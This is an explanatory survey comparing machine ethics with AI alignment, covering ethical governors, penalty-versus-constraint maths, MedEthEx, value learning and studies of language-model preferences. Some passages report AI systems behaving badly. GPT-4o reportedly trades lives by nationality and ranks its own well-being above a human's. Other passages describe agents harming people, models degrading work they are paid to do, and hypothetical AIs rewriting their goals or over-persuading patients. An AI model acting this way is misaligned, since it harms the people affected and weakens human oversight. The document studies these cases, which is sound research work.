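In the prototype, the null response meant that the robot resumed its mission without firing. The governor also notifies the robot's planner, which can look for another way to carry out the mission, and warns the operator that the action might have violated a constraint.

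Arkin and colleagues call the proportionality step utilitarian because it tries to minimize total harm. The governor therefore contains a small optimizer, but it ranks only options that have already passed the check against prohibitions, and no military gain can make up for a violation.

Arkin's group tested the prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They set the control system to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to suppress. In one scenario, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the approved zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack and sent the planner the reason. In another, the aircraft detected a convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and the rules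 of engagement required an attack. The governor rejected weapon release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, and found one that spared both. A strike from there could still kill the people in the taxi, which the rules allowed for a target of that importance.

These results show that the program applied its rules in the right order. They provide little evidence of how it would perform in a real war, because the simulation supplied correct identifications of cemeteries and convoys, and the figures for the weapons and acceptable harm were hypothetical. If the perception system mistakes a hospital for a barracks, the governor will apply the rules for a barracks. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that telling targets apart accurately was beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expected machines to eventually do it better than people.

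### A penalty compared with a filter

A utility maximizer has no separate stage for checking its actions, so anything it should take into account has to appear in its utility function, as harm to the children did in the delivery robot example. The simplest way to give it a rule is to subtract a penalty from its utility for breaking the rule.

Suppose action A is worth 10 and has a 0.2 chance of breaking a rule, while action B is worth 7 and breaks none. If the penalty for breaking the rule is L, then:

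EU(A) = 10 − 0.2L

EU(B) = 7

A scores higher than B if 0.2L is less than 3, so the penalty L must be below 15. With a penalty of 20, A scores 6 and the machine takes B. A governor that blocks every action with more than a 0.1 chance of breaking the rule also leaves only B, whatever A is worth.

Now suppose that A is worth 1,000. With the same penalty of 20, it scores 996, and the maximizer takes it. The governor still blocks it, because the chance of breaking the rule is 0.2, as before.

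| Worth of A | Penalty L | Expected utility of A | Maximizer takes | Governor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | A | B |
| 10 | 20 | 6 | B | B |
| 1,000 | 20 | 996 | A | B |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | B | B |

The last row shows that a larger penalty can restore the rule. In general, A wins whenever

L < (worth of A − worth of B) / p

where p is A's chance of breaking the rule. A designer may know that no two actions ever differ in worth by more than some amount D, and may care only about risks of at least p. Any penalty above D/p will then keep the machine from taking such a risk whenever it has a harmless alternative. If the worth never differs by more than 10 and the risks are at least 0.1, any penalty above 100 will do. This could work well for a warehouse robot whose jobs are all about equally important.

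A finite penalty cannot guarantee that a machine will follow a rule if the stakes have no upper limit, because some gain will always be large enough to outweigh it. Nor can one penalty rule out every risk of breaking the rule, however small, because the penalty needed grows without limit as the probability of a violation shrinks. An infinite penalty isn't a good solution either. Almost every real action has some tiny chance of breaking the rule, so almost every action would score minus infinity and the machine could not rank them.

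Even when the stakes are bounded, a penalty may fail to reproduce a rule that tolerates some risk. Suppose a machine can do nothing, which is worth 0 and carries no risk, take a cautious action worth 4 with a 0.1 risk, or take a bold action worth 10 with a 0.2 risk. The governor blocks only the bold action, so the machine takes the cautious one. With a penalty of L times the risk instead, the cautious action beats doing nothing only if L is below 40 and beats the bold action only if L is above 60, so no value of L makes the machine take the cautious action.

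This is an example of a general result in optimization. A penalty can replace a constraint exactly only under certain conditions, such as the existence of a suitable multiplier (L in this example), as an appendix to *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Otherwise the penalty version is an approximation, though often a useful one.

*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, adds a practical complaint. Designers usually know what level of violation they will accept, but a penalty only lets them set the rule's weight relative to everything else, and the effect of changing that weight is hard to predict. With a badly chosen penalty, the machine may solve a different problem from the one its designer intended.

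Filters also have weaknesses. The governor in the example treats a risk of 0.09 as if it were zero. A machine that takes ten independent risks of this size has about a 61 percent chance of breaking the rule at least once, yet the governor would permit them all. A penalty would count against each action. The filter also ignores how much A is worth, which can be a fault. If the 1,000 stands for lives saved and the rule is against trespassing, most people would want the machine to take the risk.

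The choice between a governor and a utility function is therefore partly substantive, because the two designs can lead to different actions given the same options and probabilities. No utility function over outcomes could reproduce the 0.1 threshold for every set of options, because expected utility always allows enough extra worth to offset a little more risk, and the threshold does not.

### Rules outside the goals

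Muehlhauser and Helm object that a strong optimizer would treat rules outside its goals as obstacles to those goals. They doubt that putting the rules inside the goals would work much better, because words like "harm" and "human" are hard to define precisely enough.

The objection is sound for the superoptimizer they describe, but Arkin was designing for a much more limited machine. His simulated aircraft chose among a few weapons and release positions, and had no general ability to reason about the governor. A check just before the action may be enough for such a system. He also picked a domain where written law already spells out much of what is required or forbidden, so fairly simple logic was sufficient. Arkin and colleagues thought healthcare and closer relationships between people and robots would need a logic suited to deeper reasoning about obligations.

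Neither field worked out how capable a system must be before a governor stops being enough. A designer would need to know this to decide whether to rely on one, and choosing between the terms "governor" and "utility function" doesn't settle it.

Companies that build language models now use a mixture of rules and values. Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, has published a constitution that describes how Claude should behave and why. It mostly explains its reasons, in the hope that Claude will use good judgment in situations no rule anticipated. But it also sets what it calls "hard constraints" on some especially high-stakes behaviors, because fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test. These constraints resemble Arkin's prohibitions in form, but they are part of the guidance meant to shape the model itself, while Arkin's are in a separate component.

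### Agents that act on reasons

Arkin's engineers wrote the constraints by hand. A more recent approach lets a machine learn which considerations count as reasons and which take priority. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed the basic design, and Dargasz built and tested a first version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University.

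In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Dargasz thinks the usual ways of adding ethics to such a program commit its designer to a disputed moral theory. Putting morality into the rewards suits consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. Filtering actions by fixed rules suits deontology, which judges actions by whether they follow rules or principles. People often make competent moral decisions by considering the reasons for and against an action, without settling this dispute, and Dargasz wanted a machine to do something similar.

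Her test world is a grid with two shores and a bridge. The agent has to deliver a package to the other side. It may meet a person on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, and people may fall into the water and drown unless it rescues them. It can learn two default rules, meaning rules that hold unless a stronger one overrides them:

δ₁: someone is on the bridge → do not push them off

δ₂: someone is in the water → rescue them

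At each step, the agent checks which of these facts are true and whether any single action would satisfy all the resulting duties. If none would, it follows the rule with the higher priority. When the agent has to rescue someone, a neural network that has learned how to reach people in the water takes control. If its only duty is not to push anyone, the agent continues its delivery while a filter called a "moral shield" removes actions likely to push someone off. The shield works much like Arkin's governor.

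The agent learns the rules and their order from a *moral judge*, which could be a person but in these experiments was a program. When the agent acts wrongly, the judge names the duty that was violated and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds the rule linking that fact to that duty if the rule is missing, and ranks it above the rules the agent had just followed.

In the main experiment, the judge taught the agent to put rescue first. Dargasz then ran 1,000 trials. The agent delivered the package in every trial and rescued someone in all 631 trials where someone ended up in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times. The two duties conflicted in 44 cases, so the pushes match the priority it had learned.

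For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent with a single reward that combined delivery and ethics. An existing method computed how much weight the ethical part needed for the best strategy always to put ethics first. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent started from its usual position. Covering every possible position required a weight of 3.56, because in one of them the agent was a step away from its delivery point and had to turn back for a rescue. As in the worked example, a penalty or reward that works in ordinary situations may be too small for a less common one.

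With a weight of about 3.5, this second agent did better than the reason-based one. It made all 1,000 deliveries, rescued people in all 874 trials in which someone fell into the water, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people would fall in, and went there to wait. The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

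Some of this advantage came from knowing one particular map very well. The method for computing the weight also requires a world without chance events, and designers have to repeat the calculation for each new version. The reason-based agent could move to a version with random events without retraining, but its fixed priority caused harm there. Dargasz started it repeatedly from a conflict between the two duties, with a 50 percent chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When a person in the water had a 10 percent chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 trials and pushed someone 456 times. At 30 percent, it made only 413 rescues and pushed someone 450 times, but still rushed to the rescue every time. Dargasz argues that this priority is still reasonable if the judge doesn't know the odds. Someone who does know them might want the agent to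 take them into account.

Two of her other experiments bear on whether a governor can simply be added to an existing agent. In one, the agent could cross either of two bridges, and a person always stood on the left one. An agent that had learned its delivery route without the filter kept trying to cross the left bridge once the filter was on, and completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. An agent trained with the filter took the right bridge and completed all of them. In the other experiment, Dargasz moved the person to the right bridge without changing the agent. Its filter had never learned to recognize danger there, and the agent pushed the person off.

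The agent and the judge also interpreted the duties slightly differently. The judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the agent's filter had learned only to avoid collisions. The rule was explicit and easy to inspect, but its meaning in practice depended on a network that had learned from rewards. The tests used small grid worlds, so the figures are little evidence of how often real robots would fail, but they do show that a designer can get the rule right and still get the wrong behavior.

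### Whether language models have utility functions

In the examples so far, a designer puts a utility function into a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm used the term this way, for a part of a future AI's goal system that assigns values to states of the world. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that one could still describe the model's choices if they were consistent enough.

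Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, since models sometimes favor whichever option comes first.

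They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the result into a probability. For example, if x's mean is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. A good fit means that one scale of value accounts for most of the choices.

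The fit improved as models got larger. Their preferences also became more consistent by a simpler measure, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as the expected utility formula requires. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

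GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged "in a meaningful sense" in the models they studied, and that developers should examine and reshape those values directly.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the finding about countries by changing the form of the question. When GPT-4o had to favor one country's people at least slightly, it again showed unequal preferences. When it could also answer "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. This suggests that the forced choice created some of the inequality. But the forced choice does not fully explain the ten-to-one figure, because a model indifferent to nationality should save the larger number of people.

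Part of the explanation may lie in how Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates. For each country they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a). When a model's utility depends little on the number of lives, *a* is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a large ratio. With *a* at 0.1, a difference of 0.23 gives a ratio of about ten to one. So the figure could come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one in a model that hardly distinguishes one life from ten.

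Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test of consistency. They point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that what matters is whether the values carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the original statements and made a "ladder" of three weaker and three stronger versions for each. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. As a statement gets better, a coherent model should choose it more often, or at least no less often.

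Across 16 model configurations, this held in 59.5 percent of cases on average. The best result was 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the stronger one about 97 percent of the time, so confusion about which was better doesn't explain the failures. The test is very strict, because the whole ladder fails for a comparison if a model chooses one version 50 percent of the time and the next one up 48 percent of the time. By a looser measure, a version's place on the ladder helped to predict the model's choices for about 95 percent of ladders. The models' preferences mostly ran in the right direction but did not form an exact scale.

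Ajayi and colleagues also found no clear rise in coherence with model size, contrary to *Utility Engineering*. In the GPT-5.4 family, with reasoning off, the smallest model scored 25.3 percent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments on a person's behalf about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers well. This is weaker evidence about the models' own values, since they were estimating someone else's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the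 preferences models show in answers to direct questions do not simply carry over to strategic games.

Even a perfectly consistent ranking would not show that a model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering*, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Sometimes the model ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

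The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to make an effort, that version won 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell the difference.

A maximizer of the kind Muehlhauser and Helm described would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked higher, at least if it believed the offer. These models may have treated the sponsor as fiction, but their work got worse when the prize was funding for a harmful cause. It won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no sponsor or cause. So the prize's purpose could affect the quality of their work, but their own rankings did not predict the effect. None of the seven was among the strongest models of 2026, and a more capable one might behave differently.

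## Teaching morality and loading values

Somebody has to choose the rules for an ethical governor or the utility function for a utility maximizer, and work out how to put them into the machine. Machine ethicists usually spoke of giving a machine moral principles or a moral education. Alignment researchers spoke of *value loading*, Bostrom's name for the problem of making chosen values an AI's own goals. Each field listed methods for doing this, and at first sight the two lists look much the same.

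### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The machine ethicists' list goes back to the 2000 article by Allen, Varner and Zinser. Wallach (2007) explains its two main terms in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. In a *top-down approach*, designers start from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's laws, and the machine evaluates every action by that theory. In a *bottom-up approach*, they let the machine explore different courses of action and reward it for praiseworthy ones, so it has to discover what is right. Wallach's models for this include evolution, which may have favored cooperation even among simple organisms, and the stages of moral development that psychologists have described in children.

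Wallach saw problems with both top-down and bottom-up approaches. Philosophers have argued for some three thousand years without settling on one theory, so no top-down machine will satisfy everyone. Such a machine will also have to cope with conflicting rules and with consequences it cannot fully calculate. Bottom-up learning is slow, even when a computer runs through many generations in seconds, and it isn't clear what goal an evolving moral agent should have. Vishwanath and Slavkovik add that designers have no control over what a bottom-up machine learns. Many machine ethicists therefore preferred a *hybrid approach*, which combines principles given in advance with learning from experience.

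### How MedEthEx learned a principle

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two programs. The first, JEREMY, is almost purely top-down. It follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, minus displeasure, for everyone it affects. The user enters the possible actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user estimates the pleasure, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and its likelihood, which JEREMY counts as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for each action.

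Suppose a nurse can give a patient's family bad news or say nothing. Telling them is very likely to be somewhat unpleasant for the son (−1 × 0.8) and somewhat likely to be a great relief to the daughter (2 × 0.5). The total is 0.2, and saying nothing scores zero, so JEREMY recommends telling them.

Anderson and colleagues abandoned this theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie duties*, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, but gave no procedure for resolving conflicts between them. The second program, MedEthEx, learned such a procedure for one kind of medical case.

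In these cases a competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, benefit the patient, and respect the patient's autonomy. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of both outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and inner obstacles, such as pain or irrational fear.

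Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. The program trained on four cases:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm (try again / accept) | Benefit (try again / accept) | Autonomy (try again / accept) | Right answer |
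|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| 2. A drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumors | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
| 4. Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

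For each case, MedEthEx subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. In case 1 the differences are −4 for harm, −4 for benefit and +3 for autonomy. It also turns each case round, to get an example of the wrong action winning. It then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The result was four rules, and one action is preferable to another if its differences satisfy any of them:

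harm ≥ −4 and benefit ≥ −4 and autonomy ≥ 3

harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1

harm ≥ 1 and benefit ≥ −4 and autonomy ≥ −2

harm ≥ −4 and benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

No difference can be lower than −4, so "≥ −4" excludes nothing. The first rule therefore means that accepting a fully autonomous decision is always right, whatever the harm. Together, the rules amount to a principle that a health worker could apply without a computer. The worker should try again only if the decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

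Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The principle also gave the right answer in the 14 that MedEthEx had not trained on. Under the principle, the health worker accepts the patient's decision in all nine fully autonomous cases and in two others where little is at stake, and tries again to change the patient's mind in the remaining seven.

Anderson and colleagues note that fixed weights for the duties could not express these relationships, and two of their training cases confirm this. Let *h*, *b* and *r* be positive weights for harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. Case 1 requires 3r > 4(h + b). Case 3 requires 2(h + b) > 2r, so h + b > r. Together they imply 3r > 4r, which is impossible. A weighted sum of the three scores therefore could not reproduce the answers, though a different utility function could, for example by adding a large bonus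 for accepting a fully autonomous decision.

MedEthEx is a hybrid, because its designers supplied the duties and it learned from cases how to rank them. This learning is modest, since the right answers came from a book on medical decision-making and the team's own ethicist, and the program can learn only where ethicists agree. The user also has to judge how autonomous a decision is, guided by questions from the program, and this may be the hardest part in practice.

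The Andersons later used the same principle to guide a machine's own actions. Their program EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell a doctor that they have refused. The likely harm grows as the hours pass, which changes the scores until reporting the refusal becomes the preferable action.

### Direct specification, value learning and extrapolated volition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered several ways to give an AI its goals. The most obvious is *direct specification*, in which the designers write the goal themselves, either as rules or as something to maximize.

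Yudkowsky had already illustrated how this can go wrong in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user gives it a photograph of her and sets it to favor outcomes in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user adds a condition against explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck.

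The user could keep adding conditions but would never finish, because people also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. A human rescuer doesn't need such a list because they already share most of these concerns. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky said that the essay is about what an AI would have to value, not what it could understand or predict.

*Value learning* avoids the list. The designers give the AI a final goal that refers to values it does not yet know, and it has to find out what they are. Bostrom's illustration is a sealed envelope. The AI's goal is to realize the values described on a piece of paper inside, and since it cannot look, it has to infer from other evidence what the paper probably says. The formula for expected utility then needs a second sum:

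EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × [ Σ P(U | e) × U(o) ]

The first sum is over outcomes, as before. The second is over candidate utility functions, and P(U | e) is the probability that U is the right one given the evidence *e*.

Suppose a care robot does not know whether its patient puts her health or her independence first. A second reminder about her medicine is worth 10 if she puts health first and −10 if she puts independence first, while keeping quiet is worth 0 and 5. If the two possibilities are equally likely:

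EU(remind) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

EU(keep quiet) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

The robot keeps quiet until it is more than 60 percent sure that she puts health first. If it could find out before choosing, it would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so it has a reason to ask her unless asking would subtract more than 5 from that. This is an attractive feature of the design, but somebody still has to specify which candidates to consider, what counts as evidence for them, and how to put them on one scale.

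Value learning also leaves open whose values the AI should learn, and in what form. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions, and act on the wishes that converge. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this type, starting from the fact that people have desires about their desires. For instance, Mary wants cake but wishes she did not want it. An AI that served her present desires would bring her cake, while one that extrapolated them might not.

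Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation would also make people's values simpler and more consistent, and would leave room for moral progress. They admit that nobody knows which method of extrapolation to use, how far different people's values would converge, or whether a computer could carry out the calculation.

### How far the two lists match

Direct specification corresponds closely to the top-down approach. In both, people decide in advance what is good or right and state it explicitly, and both have the same problems with conflicts, gaps and vague words. Value learning resembles the bottom-up approach because the machine gets its standards from evidence about people.

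Extrapolated volition has a counterpart in the Andersons' method, though no obvious one on the machine ethicists' list. The Andersons based their method on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people repeatedly revise their principles and their judgments about particular cases in light of each other. Muehlhauser and Helm use the same term for the state that extrapolated values should reach. The Andersons wanted ethicists to do the revising with a program's help, while extrapolated volition would leave most of it to the AI.

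| Machine ethics | Alignment | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Direct specification | People state the standard in advance | A theory for judging actions, or a goal to maximize |
| Bottom-up | Value learning | The machine learns from evidence about people | Learning changes the machine's standards, or only its beliefs about a fixed goal |
| Reflective equilibrium among ethicists | Coherent extrapolated volition | Revised judgments count for more than first reactions | People do the revising, or the AI predicts its result |

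The two approaches in the second row differ in what the machine has before it starts learning. A bottom-up machine may begin with no moral standard and acquire one through training, whereas Bostrom's value learner has its final goal from the start, and learning only changes its beliefs about what that goal requires. Its designers therefore have to solve part of the problem before the learning starts.

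The two fields also expect the machine to do different things with what it has learned. MedEthEx learned a moral principle and used it only to compare two actions. A value learner has a goal to maximize, so it searches for the best action it can find, including ones that nobody has thought of.

A goal does not have to take that form. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a reply to the Andersons' approach, proposes that a machine could have a single duty to "satisfice" expected welfare, meaning to reach a level that is good enough. Such a machine would have less reason to go to extremes, though the proposal would also have to exclude extreme actions that reach the required level.

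In a 2021 interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues), two philosophers asked the Andersons about value loading and whether imposing human values on a machine would wrong it. Susan Anderson answered that nobody has to respect a machine's autonomy until it shows the qualities of a full ethical agent. She also said she would not build all human values into machines, because people often behave badly. Her answer rules out copying people as they are, which Yudkowsky did not want either, but it does not rule out value loading.

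### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that existing moral theories would have terrible results if a machine maximized them without limit. They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its master orders. It has two dangerous properties. *Superpower* lets it reach its goals by methods people would not expect. *Literalness* means it follows precise specifications without the common sense people use to fill gaps in an instruction.

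They apply the test first to hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory behind JEREMY. To maximize pleasure, the genie needs an exact definition of it. According to some neuroscientists, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. With this definition, the genie could alter everyone's brain so that lying still on the ground produces as much gloss as possible. If the definition instead covers any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the genie might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each running its signal at the highest possible value. Either result would horrify most people, which suggests that they value things besides pleasure.

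Muehlhauser and Helm are not satisfied with learning from cases either. The machine may learn a pattern that all its examples happen to share, and a superoptimizer would create situations unlike any in its training. They quote a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well on new pictures from the same set but failed on later ones. In the original set, the pictures with tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. The story may be a legend, since nobody seems to have traced the original experiment, but networks do make mistakes of this kind.

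This objection only partly applies to MedEthEx. Its rules go beyond its examples, and Anderson and colleagues call some of the space the rules cover "speculative". But anyone can read the rules and check all 18 cases, which nobody could do with the network in the story. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe, and MedEthEx meets that requirement. Their point about new situations still holds, because checking the 18 cases can't establish that a real patient's situation fits one of them.

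### What the test refutes

JEREMY and the genie follow the same theory, but JEREMY is harmless. It ranks only the actions a user has typed in, so it cannot generate the option of filling the universe with tiny minds, and it leaves the user to act on its advice. The disaster in the thought experiment comes from combining the theory with enormous power and an unlimited search for better options.

Few machine ethicists were proposing such a combination. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) wanted to make artificial agents act as if they were moral, by improving existing technology in small steps. Their examples were driverless trains, hospital couriers and a credit card company's computer. The computer had blocked Allen's card at a gas station because he had driven from Texas to California without using it. They did not expect advanced robots to enslave or exterminate anyone.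 The Golem Genie gives no reason to think that a better ethical program for the credit card computer would be dangerous.

The test is therefore a strong argument against taking a moral theory that works acceptably in a small program and making it the goal of a superoptimizer, but it does not refute machine ethics as most of its researchers practiced it. Muehlhauser and Helm do not claim to have shown that every theory would fail. They had no space for many theories, including Ross's prima facie duties, for which they cite the Andersons' work. This omits one of the best-developed systems in the field, but they invite readers to test other theories themselves.

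The safety of MedEthEx's principle depends on the limits on the two actions it compares. MedEthEx scores "trying again" as −1, a mild intrusion on autonomy, which is reasonable for a doctor who raises the subject once more. But a machine with superhuman powers of persuasion could talk almost any patient into almost anything, and the scheme would still score this as −1. Anderson and colleagues left out the score of −2 for autonomy because their cases never involve forcing a treatment on anyone.

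This example requires much literalness but little superpower. A machine that was merely very persuasive would cause the problem, so machine ethicists cannot wait for a superoptimizer before applying the test. They need to know how capable a machine they are assuming in their scoring, and to recheck that assumption whenever machines become more capable.

The Andersons' main safeguard was to keep each system narrow. Susan Anderson said in the interview that, for the foreseeable future, machines would work in particular domains, each with its own duties and its own learned principle. That was a reasonable expectation for care robots, but it does not describe today's language models, since a single model can both give medical advice and write software. Michael Anderson said that he and Susan had deliberately kept to immediate, practical concerns to win over skeptics. He added that if superintelligence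 arrived before people had given much thought to how it should treat them, they would probably have little say in the matter.

### Whether a machine would keep the values it was given

Some philosophers doubted that value loading would work even if the designers chose the right values. In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather raise this objection to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. They agree with him that an AI without our evolutionary history will not share our values automatically. But they think values come from a being's nature, so if the AI's nature is alien, a directive such as "feel sympathetic towards humanity" will clash with many of its other goals. An AI that can rewrite its own program may then change some of its goals to serve others, and it will probably start with those that fit its nature least.

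Their solution is to give the AI a nature like ours, as a social being that people treat as an equal, so that an ethics like ours would follow. They accept that this would not guarantee good behavior.

Friendly AI researchers would reply as Häggström did to Müller and Cannon, that an agent judges a change to its goals by its current goals. This reply also applies to a machine with several goals, provided that it weighs them together. Suppose an AI values scientific results and human welfare equally, and its best plan yields 6 units of each, for a total of 12. If it deleted its concern for welfare, it would later choose a plan that yields 9 units of science and 1 of welfare. That plan is worth only 10 by the AI's current goals, so it keeps the concern. An AI that counted only science would prefer 9 to 6 and delete the concern. But then welfare was never part of what the AI was maximizing,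 so the designers had failed to load the value.

This answers Blake and colleagues if a machine has one consistent utility function that its designers can specify freely, because the machine then has no separate "nature" for the inserted values to conflict with. Their objection is stronger if the machine's goals compete and take turns controlling it, since whichever goal is in control could weaken the others. It is also stronger if training gives the machine some tendencies before its designers add values.

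Language models are closer to this second description. They first learn to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and later training shapes how they behave. Their preferences are also far from perfectly coherent, as Ajayi and colleagues found. But a model that has learned from human writing is less alien than the mind Blake and colleagues imagined. It may even have part of the human-like nature they recommended, although it did not grow up in a society.

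### Constitutions and encoded values

The usual methods for training language models do not fit either list neatly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers turn these choices into rewards for further training. Vishwanath and Slavkovik regard this as a way of aligning models with a human consensus. The method is bottom-up in the machine ethicists' sense and, like value learning, it uses evidence of what people prefer. But the rewards only make some kinds of answer more likely, and the model does not begin with the goal of finding out what people value.

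A *constitution* adds written principles. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, which had two stages. In the first, a model answered a request, criticized its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, replacing many of the human comparisons.

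In the machine ethicists' terms, training a model on a constitution is a hybrid approach, because people write the principles and the model learns from examples how to apply them. In Bostrom's terms, it begins as direct specification, but in ordinary language. The developers do not have to define "harm" exactly, because the model has already learned roughly what the word means from its training text. This removes some of the literalness that Muehlhauser and Helm feared. However, nobody can inspect the result as they could the four rules of MedEthEx. A constitution is easy to read, but it describes what the developers want, and the model's behavior depends on what it learned from the constitution during training.

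van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, show how the older vocabulary has shifted. Their subject is robots that go on learning after their designers have finished with them. They see two ways to align such a robot with human values. Designers could build an artificial moral agent that shares those values, or they could encode or teach a set of values, with priorities among them, to guide a robot that is not a moral agent.

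van Lier and colleagues consider the first option unrealistic. They use Himma's strict definition of a moral agent, which in his view requires consciousness. Even if engineers managed to build one, it could choose values different from ours. They find four difficulties with the second option: who has the authority to choose the values, which values to choose, what to do when values change, and whether engineers can teach a robot values in their full complexity.

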